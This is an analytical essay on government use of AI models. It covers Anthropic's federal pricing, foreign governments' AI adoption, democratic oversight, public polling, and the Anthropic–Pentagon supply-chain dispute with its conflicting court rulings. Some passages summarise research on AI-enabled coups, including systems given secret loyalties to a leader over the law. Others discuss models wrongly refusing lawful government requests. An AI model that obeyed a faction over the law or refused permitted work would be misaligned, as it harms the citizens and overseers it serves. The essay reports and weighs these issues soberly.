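On 27 October 2026, four days before its $1 offer was due to expire, Anthropic announced a new GSA agreement. Agencies now pay for what they use, at a 40 percent discount and with no minimum, according to Business Today. The agreement covers all three branches of the federal government as well as state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Anthropic estimates that it could save the government $1 billion. At a 40 percent discount, governments would save that much by paying Anthropic $1.5 billion for purchases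 with a list price of $2.5 billion.

Low introductory prices are common in software. They let an agency try a product with little risk, but they also make the product harder to give up. An agency that has spent a year building its procedures around Claude would have to retrain staff and rewrite instructions to stop using it, and under the new terms its bill grows with every task it adds.

Anthropic says that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude. No one has independently verified the figure, and it doesn't show how many people in each organisation use Claude. For comparison, the United States has about 90,000 local governments, though one government can contain many organisations. Anthropic also reports that use by federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year, even though the Trump administration told federal agencies in February to stop using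 the company's technology. Anthropic doesn't give a starting figure for that growth.

The company's evidence of benefits is similarly thin. In a four-week pilot, 71 percent of 34 software developers at Utah state agencies reported saving at least 20 hours. That would be an eighth of their working time, but people often misjudge how long a task would have taken without help. Anthropic also says that a state team used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes, instead of the usual two to three days.

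How easily officials can check Claude's work depends on the task. A developer can run the code it writes to see whether it works, and a clerk can read a drafted letter before sending it. Checking a summary of a long case file takes longer, because the clerk has to search the file for what the summary left out. Officials under pressure to save time are therefore least likely to check this kind of work, where errors are hardest to see.

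### Other governments

Ukraine has strong reasons to automate its weapons, but camouflage limits what the software can do. According to an interview in Air Force Times, automatic targeting captures less than half of targets, and the risk of harming civilians also makes Ukrainian drone companies cautious.

Britain has published more about its civil use of AI. In 2025 the government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. A language model found recurring themes and sorted the responses under them, and officials checked the results before using them. The government reported that the model's sorting was close to that of human analysts. The Guardian found in June 2025 that Britain had no overall agreement with the AI companies and paid for use through its existing cloud contracts. Britain can therefore change suppliers more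 easily than an agency whose work depends on one company's product.

In China, Shenzhen's Futian district announced in February 2025 that it had put 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek's models to work on tasks such as formatting documents and sending residents' complaints to the right office. The district says a human guardian supervises each one. C4ISRNET, a defence news site, wrote in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had reportedly used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems, although neither company offers its services in China.

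DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone download, alter and use it for nearly any purpose. A government that runs such a model on its own computers needs no contract with the developer. It can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer has no way of knowing how the model is used.

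## How can a government adopt AI in ways its citizens did not choose?

Citizens often know as little as the developer about how their government uses an open model, and hardly more about how it uses the models it rents. But nobody expects citizens to vote on every piece of software their government uses, so choosing a use must require less than a referendum.

Citizens can have a say in their government's use of AI in four ways. A legislature can pass a statute that names the purpose, or it can approve funding for the use. The government can give public notice, so that people can object beforehand or vote against whoever is responsible afterwards. A court can review the use when someone harmed by the use complains. A statute gives citizens the most say, because elected members have to debate the purpose in public and go on record. Notice and court review don't authorise the use, but they let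 people correct a decision that somebody else made for them.

Citizens can therefore have chosen a use to different degrees. If a statute tells a welfare office to look for fraud with software and gives claimants a right of appeal, citizens have a strong claim to have chosen that use through their representatives. They have hardly any claim if the office does the same under a general software contract that claimants never hear about. Choice also differs from approval, since people may like a system that nobody asked them about or dislike one that their representatives properly enacted.

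### Buying without a vote

Legislatures control governments largely by controlling their spending, but this works badly for software. US agencies may spend money only for the purposes Congress approved, but Congress often defines those purposes very broadly, such as operating and maintaining the Army. A $200 million AI contract is only about 0.02 percent of the Pentagon's budget. When OpenAI offered ChatGPT to civilian agencies for $1 per agency, budget committees had almost no spending to examine. Congress can still ask questions about a use of AI or forbid it, but it must first learn that the use exists.

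Governments can also easily put a general-purpose model to new uses. A police force with number-plate cameras needs a different tool to recognise faces, but an official can give a language model a new task by typing a different instruction, with no purchase and usually no new contract. Jonathan Guyer, who helped run a survey on military AI, said in Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) that people would be shocked to learn that intelligence officers use the same product they use for homework.

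Equipment can spread in this way too. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, the British government promised ten vans with this equipment to seven police forces, and Bedfordshire's force then lent its vans to Cambridgeshire's for use in Peterborough. A force can therefore start using the technology without buying it. More than a dozen forces in England and Wales have now used it. POST, the British Parliament's science office, calls the law that governs them a "patchwork". The government consulted the public on a new legal framework only after the vans were in use, and that consultation ended in February 2026.

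### Secrecy, and the cost of turning back

Only 8 percent of Americans had heard "a lot" about their military's use of AI in the war with Iran, according to a survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov that Mother Jones reports. Secrecy only partly explains this, because newspapers had written about Maven and Claude since the war's first week. But officials largely decide what newspapers can find out, and they are most likely to reveal a military use of AI when it supports an argument they want to win. In June Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wrote that xAI's model Grok had enabled American forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He was helping to argue that Elon Musk's data centres matter to national security.

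Secrecy can also prevent court review. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a US surveillance law, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not show that the government would intercept their own communications. A person who doesn't know that a model has summarised her records likewise can't show a court that it did.

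Dependence on a supplier makes it harder to reverse a decision, even after everyone knows about it. Suppose an agency pays $10 million a year for a system that brings $8 million a year in benefits. The legislature would have rejected the system if it had considered it at the start. But by the time it does, the agency has dismissed the people who used to do the work, and rebuilding the old office would cost $15 million. Keeping the system for the next five years would lose only $10 million, so the legislature now has a good reason to keep it.

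The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude suggests that these costs are real. It blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, but *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that in October it was still unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. The Maven platform may be even harder to replace. Taxpayers funded its development, but Palantir owns it, licenses it to the military, and holds both the data and the tools that analyse them. Toh and Mullins trace this dependence to the government's loss of its own ability to build and maintain what it uses. American planners dictated terms to industry in the Second World War, but the government increasingly gave up that ability from the end of the 1970s.

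Competition among developers reduces one part of the problem, because OpenAI's models can replace Claude for some work, but it helps much less with a platform that every model has to connect to. Toh and Mullins accept that buying commercial technology can save the government money and don't want it to stop, but they think it must rebuild enough expertise to control what it buys.

### Old rules and cheap reading

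American privacy law restricts how the government gets information more than what it does with it afterwards. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect the records people give to a bank or the numbers they dial through a phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it made an exception for a week or more of phone location records, for which police now generally need a warrant.

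*Carpenter* concerned records that the police demanded from phone companies. Data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, sell location records from phone apps to anyone who pays. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it did not think the ruling required a warrant to buy location records. Toh and Mullins report that Maven contains data from brokers, though they don't say how much of it concerns Americans.

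For a long time this gap mattered less because somebody had to read the records. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a 2012 case about GPS tracking that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Ordinary databases weakened this practical protection years ago by making it easy to search names and dates. Language models weaken it further because they can also read messages, complaints and case notes.

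The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose an agency holds 20,000 tokens of records on each person. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so each file has about 15,000 words. A model reads each file and writes a 500-token summary, at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written.

| | Model | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one file | 8 cents | 1 hour, at 250 words a minute |
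| Writing one summary | 1 cent | Not counted |
| A million people | $90,000 | 1 million hours, or 500 analysts for a year |
| Cost at $50 an hour | n/a | $50 million |

The model is about 550 times cheaper than analysts. Buying the records, matching them to the right people and running a secure system would add to the $90,000, perhaps more than doubling it. Mistakes would add more. If the model wrongly flags 1 percent of the million people as suspicious, an analyst would need 10,000 hours to reread those 10,000 files. Still, a government can find $90,000 in an existing budget, while to read a million files by hand it would have had to ask its legislature for 500 analysts.

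The agency in this example doesn't have to break any rule about obtaining data, because it reads what it already holds or has bought. A contract that allows any lawful use would therefore permit the project unless another statute or an internal rule forbids it. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the files that federal agencies keep on individuals, but it has wide exceptions.

The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance particularly concerned analysis of records such as people's locations. In a podcast quoted in The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, described the same limit as a refusal to let the department "bulk collect public information on people". Both descriptions can be true, since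 a model can reveal someone's private life by combining pieces of information that are each public.

### Fewer people who can refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that rulers have always depended on the cooperation of other people, such as soldiers who follow orders and officials who carry out policies. A leader who goes too far risks their refusal. AI that can do their work would remove the need to persuade them. A small group, possibly including a fairly elected head of government, could then take power illegally.

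South Korea gives a recent example of what would be lost. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, legislators managed to enter the parliament building and vote it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

The argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* depends on three conditions. First, the systems must be able to replace people, including in the use of force. The paper discusses AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack. Second, the systems must obey a particular leader over the law. A head of state might order them built that way, or someone with access to their training might give them a secret loyalty. Third, access to such systems must be limited to a few people, because a legislature or rival faction with equally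 capable AI could detect or resist a coup.

Today's systems do not meet the first condition. Maven's vision software made too many mistakes in the 2024 tests to replace its analysts, and people still fly, load and repair the aircraft. But a weaker version of the argument applies long before AI can replace everyone, because a project with fewer staff has fewer people who might object. Suppose each of the 500 analysts in the illustration has a 1 percent chance of refusing or alerting a journalist, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is more than 99 percent. If five people can run the same project with a model, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Colleagues influence one another, so the real chances would differ from these, but the gap would probably still be large.

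People used to do some of the work that AI now does in war, and doing it gave them a chance to object. Mother Jones cites a Military Times report that Claude drafts a legal justification for each strike in Maven. A lawyer writing that justification would have to notice if there wasn't one, but might miss this when signing a fluent draft. A conscientious lawyer could, however, use the time saved to check more cases.

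Human refusal has never been a dependable safeguard, and many officials have carried out terrible orders. An official who refuses may also be obstructing a policy that people voted for. A model trained to decline unlawful orders could be more reliable than a person, because every copy would decline. Whether such a model is a good safeguard therefore depends largely on who decides what it refuses.

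### The case for letting governments decide

Much of this can be described as ordinary representative government. Ministers and presidents act under law, and courts can stop them when they break it. When senators asked about AI in the Iran war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Their committee could question him in public and help cut his budget.

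Voters also elect governments so that they don't have to make such choices themselves, just as they don't vote on which radio a soldier carries. A legislature that had to approve every new use of a model would decide slowly and often badly, because its members know less about the work than the people who do it. Voters have even less say if a developer decides instead, because they don't elect its chief executive. Michael argued after the dispute with Anthropic that the military can't leave its rules to one private company.

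Governments also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. If the Pentagon published how Maven ranks its targets, an enemy would learn what to disguise. A few legislators with security clearances can examine such a system on the public's behalf.

Citizens did not choose the harms of delay either. A pilot may die because a warning took twenty minutes to arrive, and a family may wait months for a benefit because clerks are reading files by hand. A Pentagon strategy document quoted in The New American states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That could well be true in a war against an enemy that uses AI.

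This defence is convincing for uses that resemble what a government already does and that voters can learn about. It is less convincing when voters can't learn about a use, because people who delegate a decision need to be able to take it back. Informing them rarely requires publishing technical secrets. A government can announce that it uses AI to choose targets, and what checks it requires, without revealing how the software ranks a missile battery. The appeal to law is also weaker where the law predates the capability. Buying location records may be legal even though no legislator considered what a model could do with them. Somebody also has to weigh delay against the risk of error, and in that strategy document an executive department did so for everyone.

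### What people tell pollsters

If voters have delegated these decisions and are content with the result, polls should show some support for it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults by phone on 19–23 March, during the Iran war. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult ran on 6–8 March for an advocacy group that wants more AI safeguards, covered 2,200 adults. Quoted words in the table come from the poll questions, and the remaining respondents were unsure or gave no answer.

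| Poll | Use of AI | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | "the military using AI to select military targets" | 36% | 51% |
| Quinnipiac University | "the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes" | 45% | 44% |
| ARI | AI weapons that "decide on their own when to take a human life in war" | 29% | 57% |
| ARI | Government AI to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens" | 24% | 62% |

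Support for surveillance is almost twice as high in one poll as in the other. Quinnipiac's question gives a reassuring purpose and doesn't mention who is being watched, while ARI's mentions American citizens but gives no purpose. Both questions fairly describe something a government might do, and officials and their critics can each quote the poll they prefer.

Opinion on using AI to select targets divides sharply by party. Republicans supported it by 56 to 27 percent, and Democrats opposed it by 72 to 20. An administration that relies on Republican votes can reasonably say that its own supporters back the policy, but it can't say that the country does.

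Public opinion also depends on what the AI does. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. A defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention" had the lowest average rating in every country, below uses such as identifying "potential targets for future air strikes". Even so, its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

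Question wording and timing may explain why that finding differs from Quinnipiac's, in which 51 percent of Americans opposed AI target selection. Identifying a potential target leaves more to a person than selecting one does. The nine-country survey also took place in January, before the Iran war and the school strike in Minab. Gallup's 2025 survey, which also preceded those events, found only 48 percent opposed to developing autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries.

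Jungherr and colleagues found that the best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI in general benefits society. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country could not do without something so powerful. Many respondents were probably judging AI as a whole, which they know something about, rather than its military use, so their answers are a weak substitute for a choice made after a public debate.

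Americans also do not seem to think that an election settles the matter. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) describes a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults, conducted in February during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Asked to choose, 53 percent said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology, and 29 percent said companies should have to give the military full access. The first answer mentioned bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the second mentioned national security, so both included something attractive. In ARI's poll, 60 percent had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them.

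In a survey by Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, 37 percent of voters said they would renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act only with restrictions on buying personal data, and another 37 percent said they would not renew it at all.

The argument that delay is harmful also has public support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September, in which most people wanted AI development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A government could claim public backing for slowing development or for outpacing China, but the poll is little help in deciding what to do when the two conflict.

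British opinion on police facial recognition is much more favourable. In a survey the Home Office commissioned in 2025, 64 percent of the public supported police use of the technology and 11 percent opposed it, according to POST. So the forces that adopted it under a patchwork of older laws were doing something most people seem to want. But a survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales, reported by the University of Reading in 2026, found that while 89 percent backed facial recognition in criminal investigations, only about 55 percent trusted the police to use it responsibly. In 2020, 63 percent trusted them, although that survey covered the whole United Kingdom.

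Polls on governments' administrative use of AI are harder to find. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, a survey of 970 adults in England and Wales in February 2026, found that people were uncomfortable with AI chatbots even though they supported facial recognition. This is a reason not to assume that the public minds administrative AI less than AI used to look for criminals. It would be useful to poll people on whether a model should be allowed to summarise a benefit claim before an official decides on it, and whether the claimant should be told.

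## Who should limit military and surveillance use, the developer or the government?

The February poll on whether AI companies should be allowed to restrict how others use their technology was taken during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over such restrictions. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept a supplier's limits on any lawful use. Two federal courts have since ruled on the government's response, one in favor of Anthropic and the other in favor of the government.

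### From contract talks to a blacklist

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of the dispute and sets out facts that the two sides mostly agreed on. The Pentagon had worked under both restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. It had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users.

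In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so other developers faced the same demand.

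Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He thought Claude could not yet operate lethal weapons reliably enough without human control. Anthropic argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" and that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

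Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and forbade any company that does business with the military to have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped an airline that carries soldiers from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

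The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. Anthropic received its notices on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### One dispute under two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws that let the government exclude risky suppliers of technology. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law.

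The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command forces. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The Secretary must decide in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered.

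The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and ends its list of actions with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". It also requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but Hegseth declared an urgent national security interest and acted at once.

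Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the 2018 act requires challenges to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic's challenge to the other designation, and to the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted, went to Lin in San Francisco.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the risk** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
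| **End of the definition** | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| **Court** | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| **Early ruling** | 26 March: Lin blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| **Main ruling** | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 to 1 |

Lin's injunction of 26 March also blocked Trump's and Hegseth's broader orders while the case continued, but it left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means. Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military gets vital AI during a war. The Pentagon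 could therefore keep excluding Anthropic, even though Lin had blocked the parallel designation.

### Lin's finding of retaliation

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for what they say. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

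Lin inferred the government's motive from its own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post, and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any concern about a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

The government replied that it had acted only after Anthropic refused a contract term, and that it would not have kept negotiating if the company's speech were the problem. This is a reasonable argument, because Amodei had criticised military uses of AI for years without losing any work. But Lin thought the talks were just as consistent with retaliation, since officials may have wanted to make a public example of Anthropic first and quietly make a deal later.

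The security case against Anthropic had also weakened by August. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contest, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. The remaining risk was that a future model might have hidden flaws, which could happen with any developer.

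Lin also ruled that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under § 3252, which she read as aimed at covert sabotage rather than at a company that argues openly about its terms. She found that the government had also violated due process by punishing Anthropic before giving it a chance to correct the mistake about remote control. The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic had no statutory basis. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

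### Katsas, Henderson and the word "manipulate"

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" its product under the 2018 act because training Claude not to perform certain tasks changes how it works. Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he wrote that the act's definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to an Associated Press report on myMotherLode.

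He feared that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when soldiers needed it, because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce contract limits through training. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he based this on Claude's refusal of some tasks that government users requested and on a dispute over whether Claude's terms allowed its use in an overseas operation.

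Both facts look weaker in Lin's account. The refusals the government cited in her court happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the overseas case, an Anthropic executive talking with a software vendor had questioned a use of Claude, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

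The fear that a model will wrongly refuse a military request still has some basis, because testing can miss rare refusals. If a model wrongly declines one request in a thousand, the Pentagon could try a thousand separate requests and have a 37 percent chance of seeing no refusals. But a model from OpenAI or Google could fail in the same way, so the difference was Anthropic's insistence on particular limits.

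Katsas deferred to the Pentagon on the remaining points. He concluded that it could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, and that a chance to object afterwards satisfied due process because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. He also rejected the retaliation claim because he found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

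Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, using a standard rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. If a sign forbids "knives, guns or other items", a guard should not confiscate an umbrella. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she would limit it to subversive or deceptive manipulation. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

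Under that reading, according to National Law Review, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government its product, and one that can send updates could "manipulate" it. The Secretary would still have to find that the risk was significant and that milder measures were not reasonably available. But Katsas' acceptance of the clean break suggests that courts will not examine the second finding very closely.

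The different wording of the two statutes explains how careful judges could let one designation stand and not the other. Katsas himself wrote that he had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. But the wording does not explain why Lin found retaliation and Katsas found an ordinary contract dispute. Part of the reason may be that they were reviewing different orders. Lin was also judging a ban across the whole government and a ban on private business with Anthropic, which a disagreement over military contract terms can hardly explain. Such a disagreement more easily explains why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, which is what Katsas had to judge. However, Lin found that the § 3252 designation was retaliation too, and the two rulings are hard to reconcile on that point.

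### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. Anthropic argues that the panel turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own precedents on due process and that the panel ignored evidence of retaliation. Lin had relied on one such precedent, from August, in which the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai before labelling it a Chinese military company.

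Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

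By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case and still rule against Anthropic.

The § 4713 designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Contractors don't know how far the ban extends, for example whether it covers an accounting program that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a military contract. Because Lin blocked the President's order, civilian agencies can still buy Claude, as the October agreement with the General Services Administration shows.

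### The case against a supplier's veto

The best argument for the Pentagon is that a supplier like Anthropic, which can withhold or alter a critical technology, creates a risk even if it means no harm. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made this argument in a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It also argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the American people (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the brief).

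According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting during the negotiations in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but if an officer has to call the company during an attack, the company has a part in the decision, however good its judgment. Voters can't remove the company's managers, and a later owner might want different limits, such as a ban on helping an ally the owner dislikes.

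This is a strong reason for the Pentagon not to depend on Anthropic, but a much weaker one for designating the company a national security risk, because the Pentagon could have let the contract lapse and bought another model. The government answers that ending its own contract would not stop contractors from building Claude into the systems they sell to the military. Katsas accepted that a complete exclusion was necessary, while Lin pointed out that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors.

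Michael has since described Anthropic's limits as much broader than the two in the court record. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and that the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities". A supplier that refused all these uses would be of little use to an army. But according to The Vanguard USA's summary of Anthropic's rehearing petition, the company had agreed to drop every restriction except those two in the court record.

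### The case for a supplier's right to refuse

Companies often decline government work, and hardly anyone calls it a veto. A supplier that refuses to take part in a use leaves the government free to find one that will. When Google let its Maven contract lapse after employees protested, the project continued with other suppliers. Anthropic also stated its conditions openly, so the Pentagon could decide whether Claude was worth having on those terms.

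Anthropic has a different kind of authority for each of its two refusals. A company that trained a model and saw it fail has expertise about whether that model should control a weapon. The Pentagon can run its own tests, but it should want to hear such a warning, and punishing the company for giving one discourages future warnings. On domestic surveillance, Anthropic was making a political judgment about privacy and the state of the law. It has no special authority to settle that question for the country, but it doesn't need any to decide what it will sell.

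The case for letting a supplier refuse is weakest when nobody else makes an adequate product, because a refusal can then amount to a veto. Suppose only one developer had a model that could detect a certain kind of cyberattack. If it refused to let the military use the model, an unelected company would be deciding what the country could defend against. The supplier's case is strongest when there are many good substitutes, because a refusal then threatens defence very little, though it also prevents very little.

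The Pentagon's situation was between these extremes. Hegseth had other vendors, but in October it was still unclear whether they had adequately replaced Claude. Anthropic's refusal caused the military delays and trouble without giving the company lasting control over what the military does.

### How rivals weakened the refusal

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and other companies soon agreed to supply the classified networks too. No public evidence shows that any of them has supplied a model for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But if the Pentagon isn't using AI for those purposes, Anthropic's refusal can't be the reason, because the Pentagon has other suppliers.

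One refusal achieves little in a competitive market. For example, if five developers offer equally good models and each has an even chance of refusing a certain use, the chance that all five refuse is about 3 percent. If the government punishes refusals and this lowers each developer's chance of refusing to one in five, all five will refuse about once in 3,000 cases. These hypothetical figures assume that the developers decide independently. Companies that expected their rivals to refuse would find it easier to refuse too. The employees of Google and OpenAI were hoping for this when they asked their companies not to be divided.

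The designation meant that refusing could cost Anthropic far more than the contract was worth. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least ten times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

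Katsas noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion after the exclusion, so the punishment evidently did not ruin the company. But Anthropic grew while Lin's injunction was blocking the widest measures, and a smaller developer might not survive long enough to get an injunction. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. A rival deciding whether to keep a limit in its own contract now has to consider the risk of punishment as well as the lost sale.

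### What a clause binds, and who can check it

OpenAI's national security principles of July 2026 also exclude certain uses, and the limits it says are in its Pentagon agreement are, as written, close to what Anthropic asked for. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked, but he was writing about a rival that had just taken Anthropic's customer. It is more useful to compare how each company can enforce its limits.

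A published principle binds only the company that publishes it, which can revise it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause training. A contract term also binds the government, but its effect depends on its wording and on who interprets it. If a clause forbids "mass" surveillance, the parties may disagree about whether it covers buying the location records of a million people. If the same contract allows any lawful use, they may also disagree about which clause prevails.

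Even a clear clause is hard to enforce if the developer can't see what its customer does. Claude Gov keeps risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the requests. The record that would reveal a breach belonged to the department that the clause was supposed to restrain. According to Lin's order, Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them on a model in use. OpenAI may have better access, since its engineers can work inside the military, but the government has redacted the oversight section of OpenAI's contract.

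Asking questions is also risky for a supplier, though it has to ask them to find out whether its customer is keeping to the contract. Michael cited the comment about the overseas operation in his memo as evidence of hostility, and Katsas cited it in his opinion as a reason for the Pentagon to worry, even though the comment led to no attempt to stop anything.

A developer can instead train a model to decline the forbidden tasks. The limit then still applies on the classified network, even if no one monitors the model's use. Katsas and Lin could describe Anthropic's power so differently because the company cannot access a copy of Claude that the Pentagon has installed, but it can decide through training what the next copy will do.

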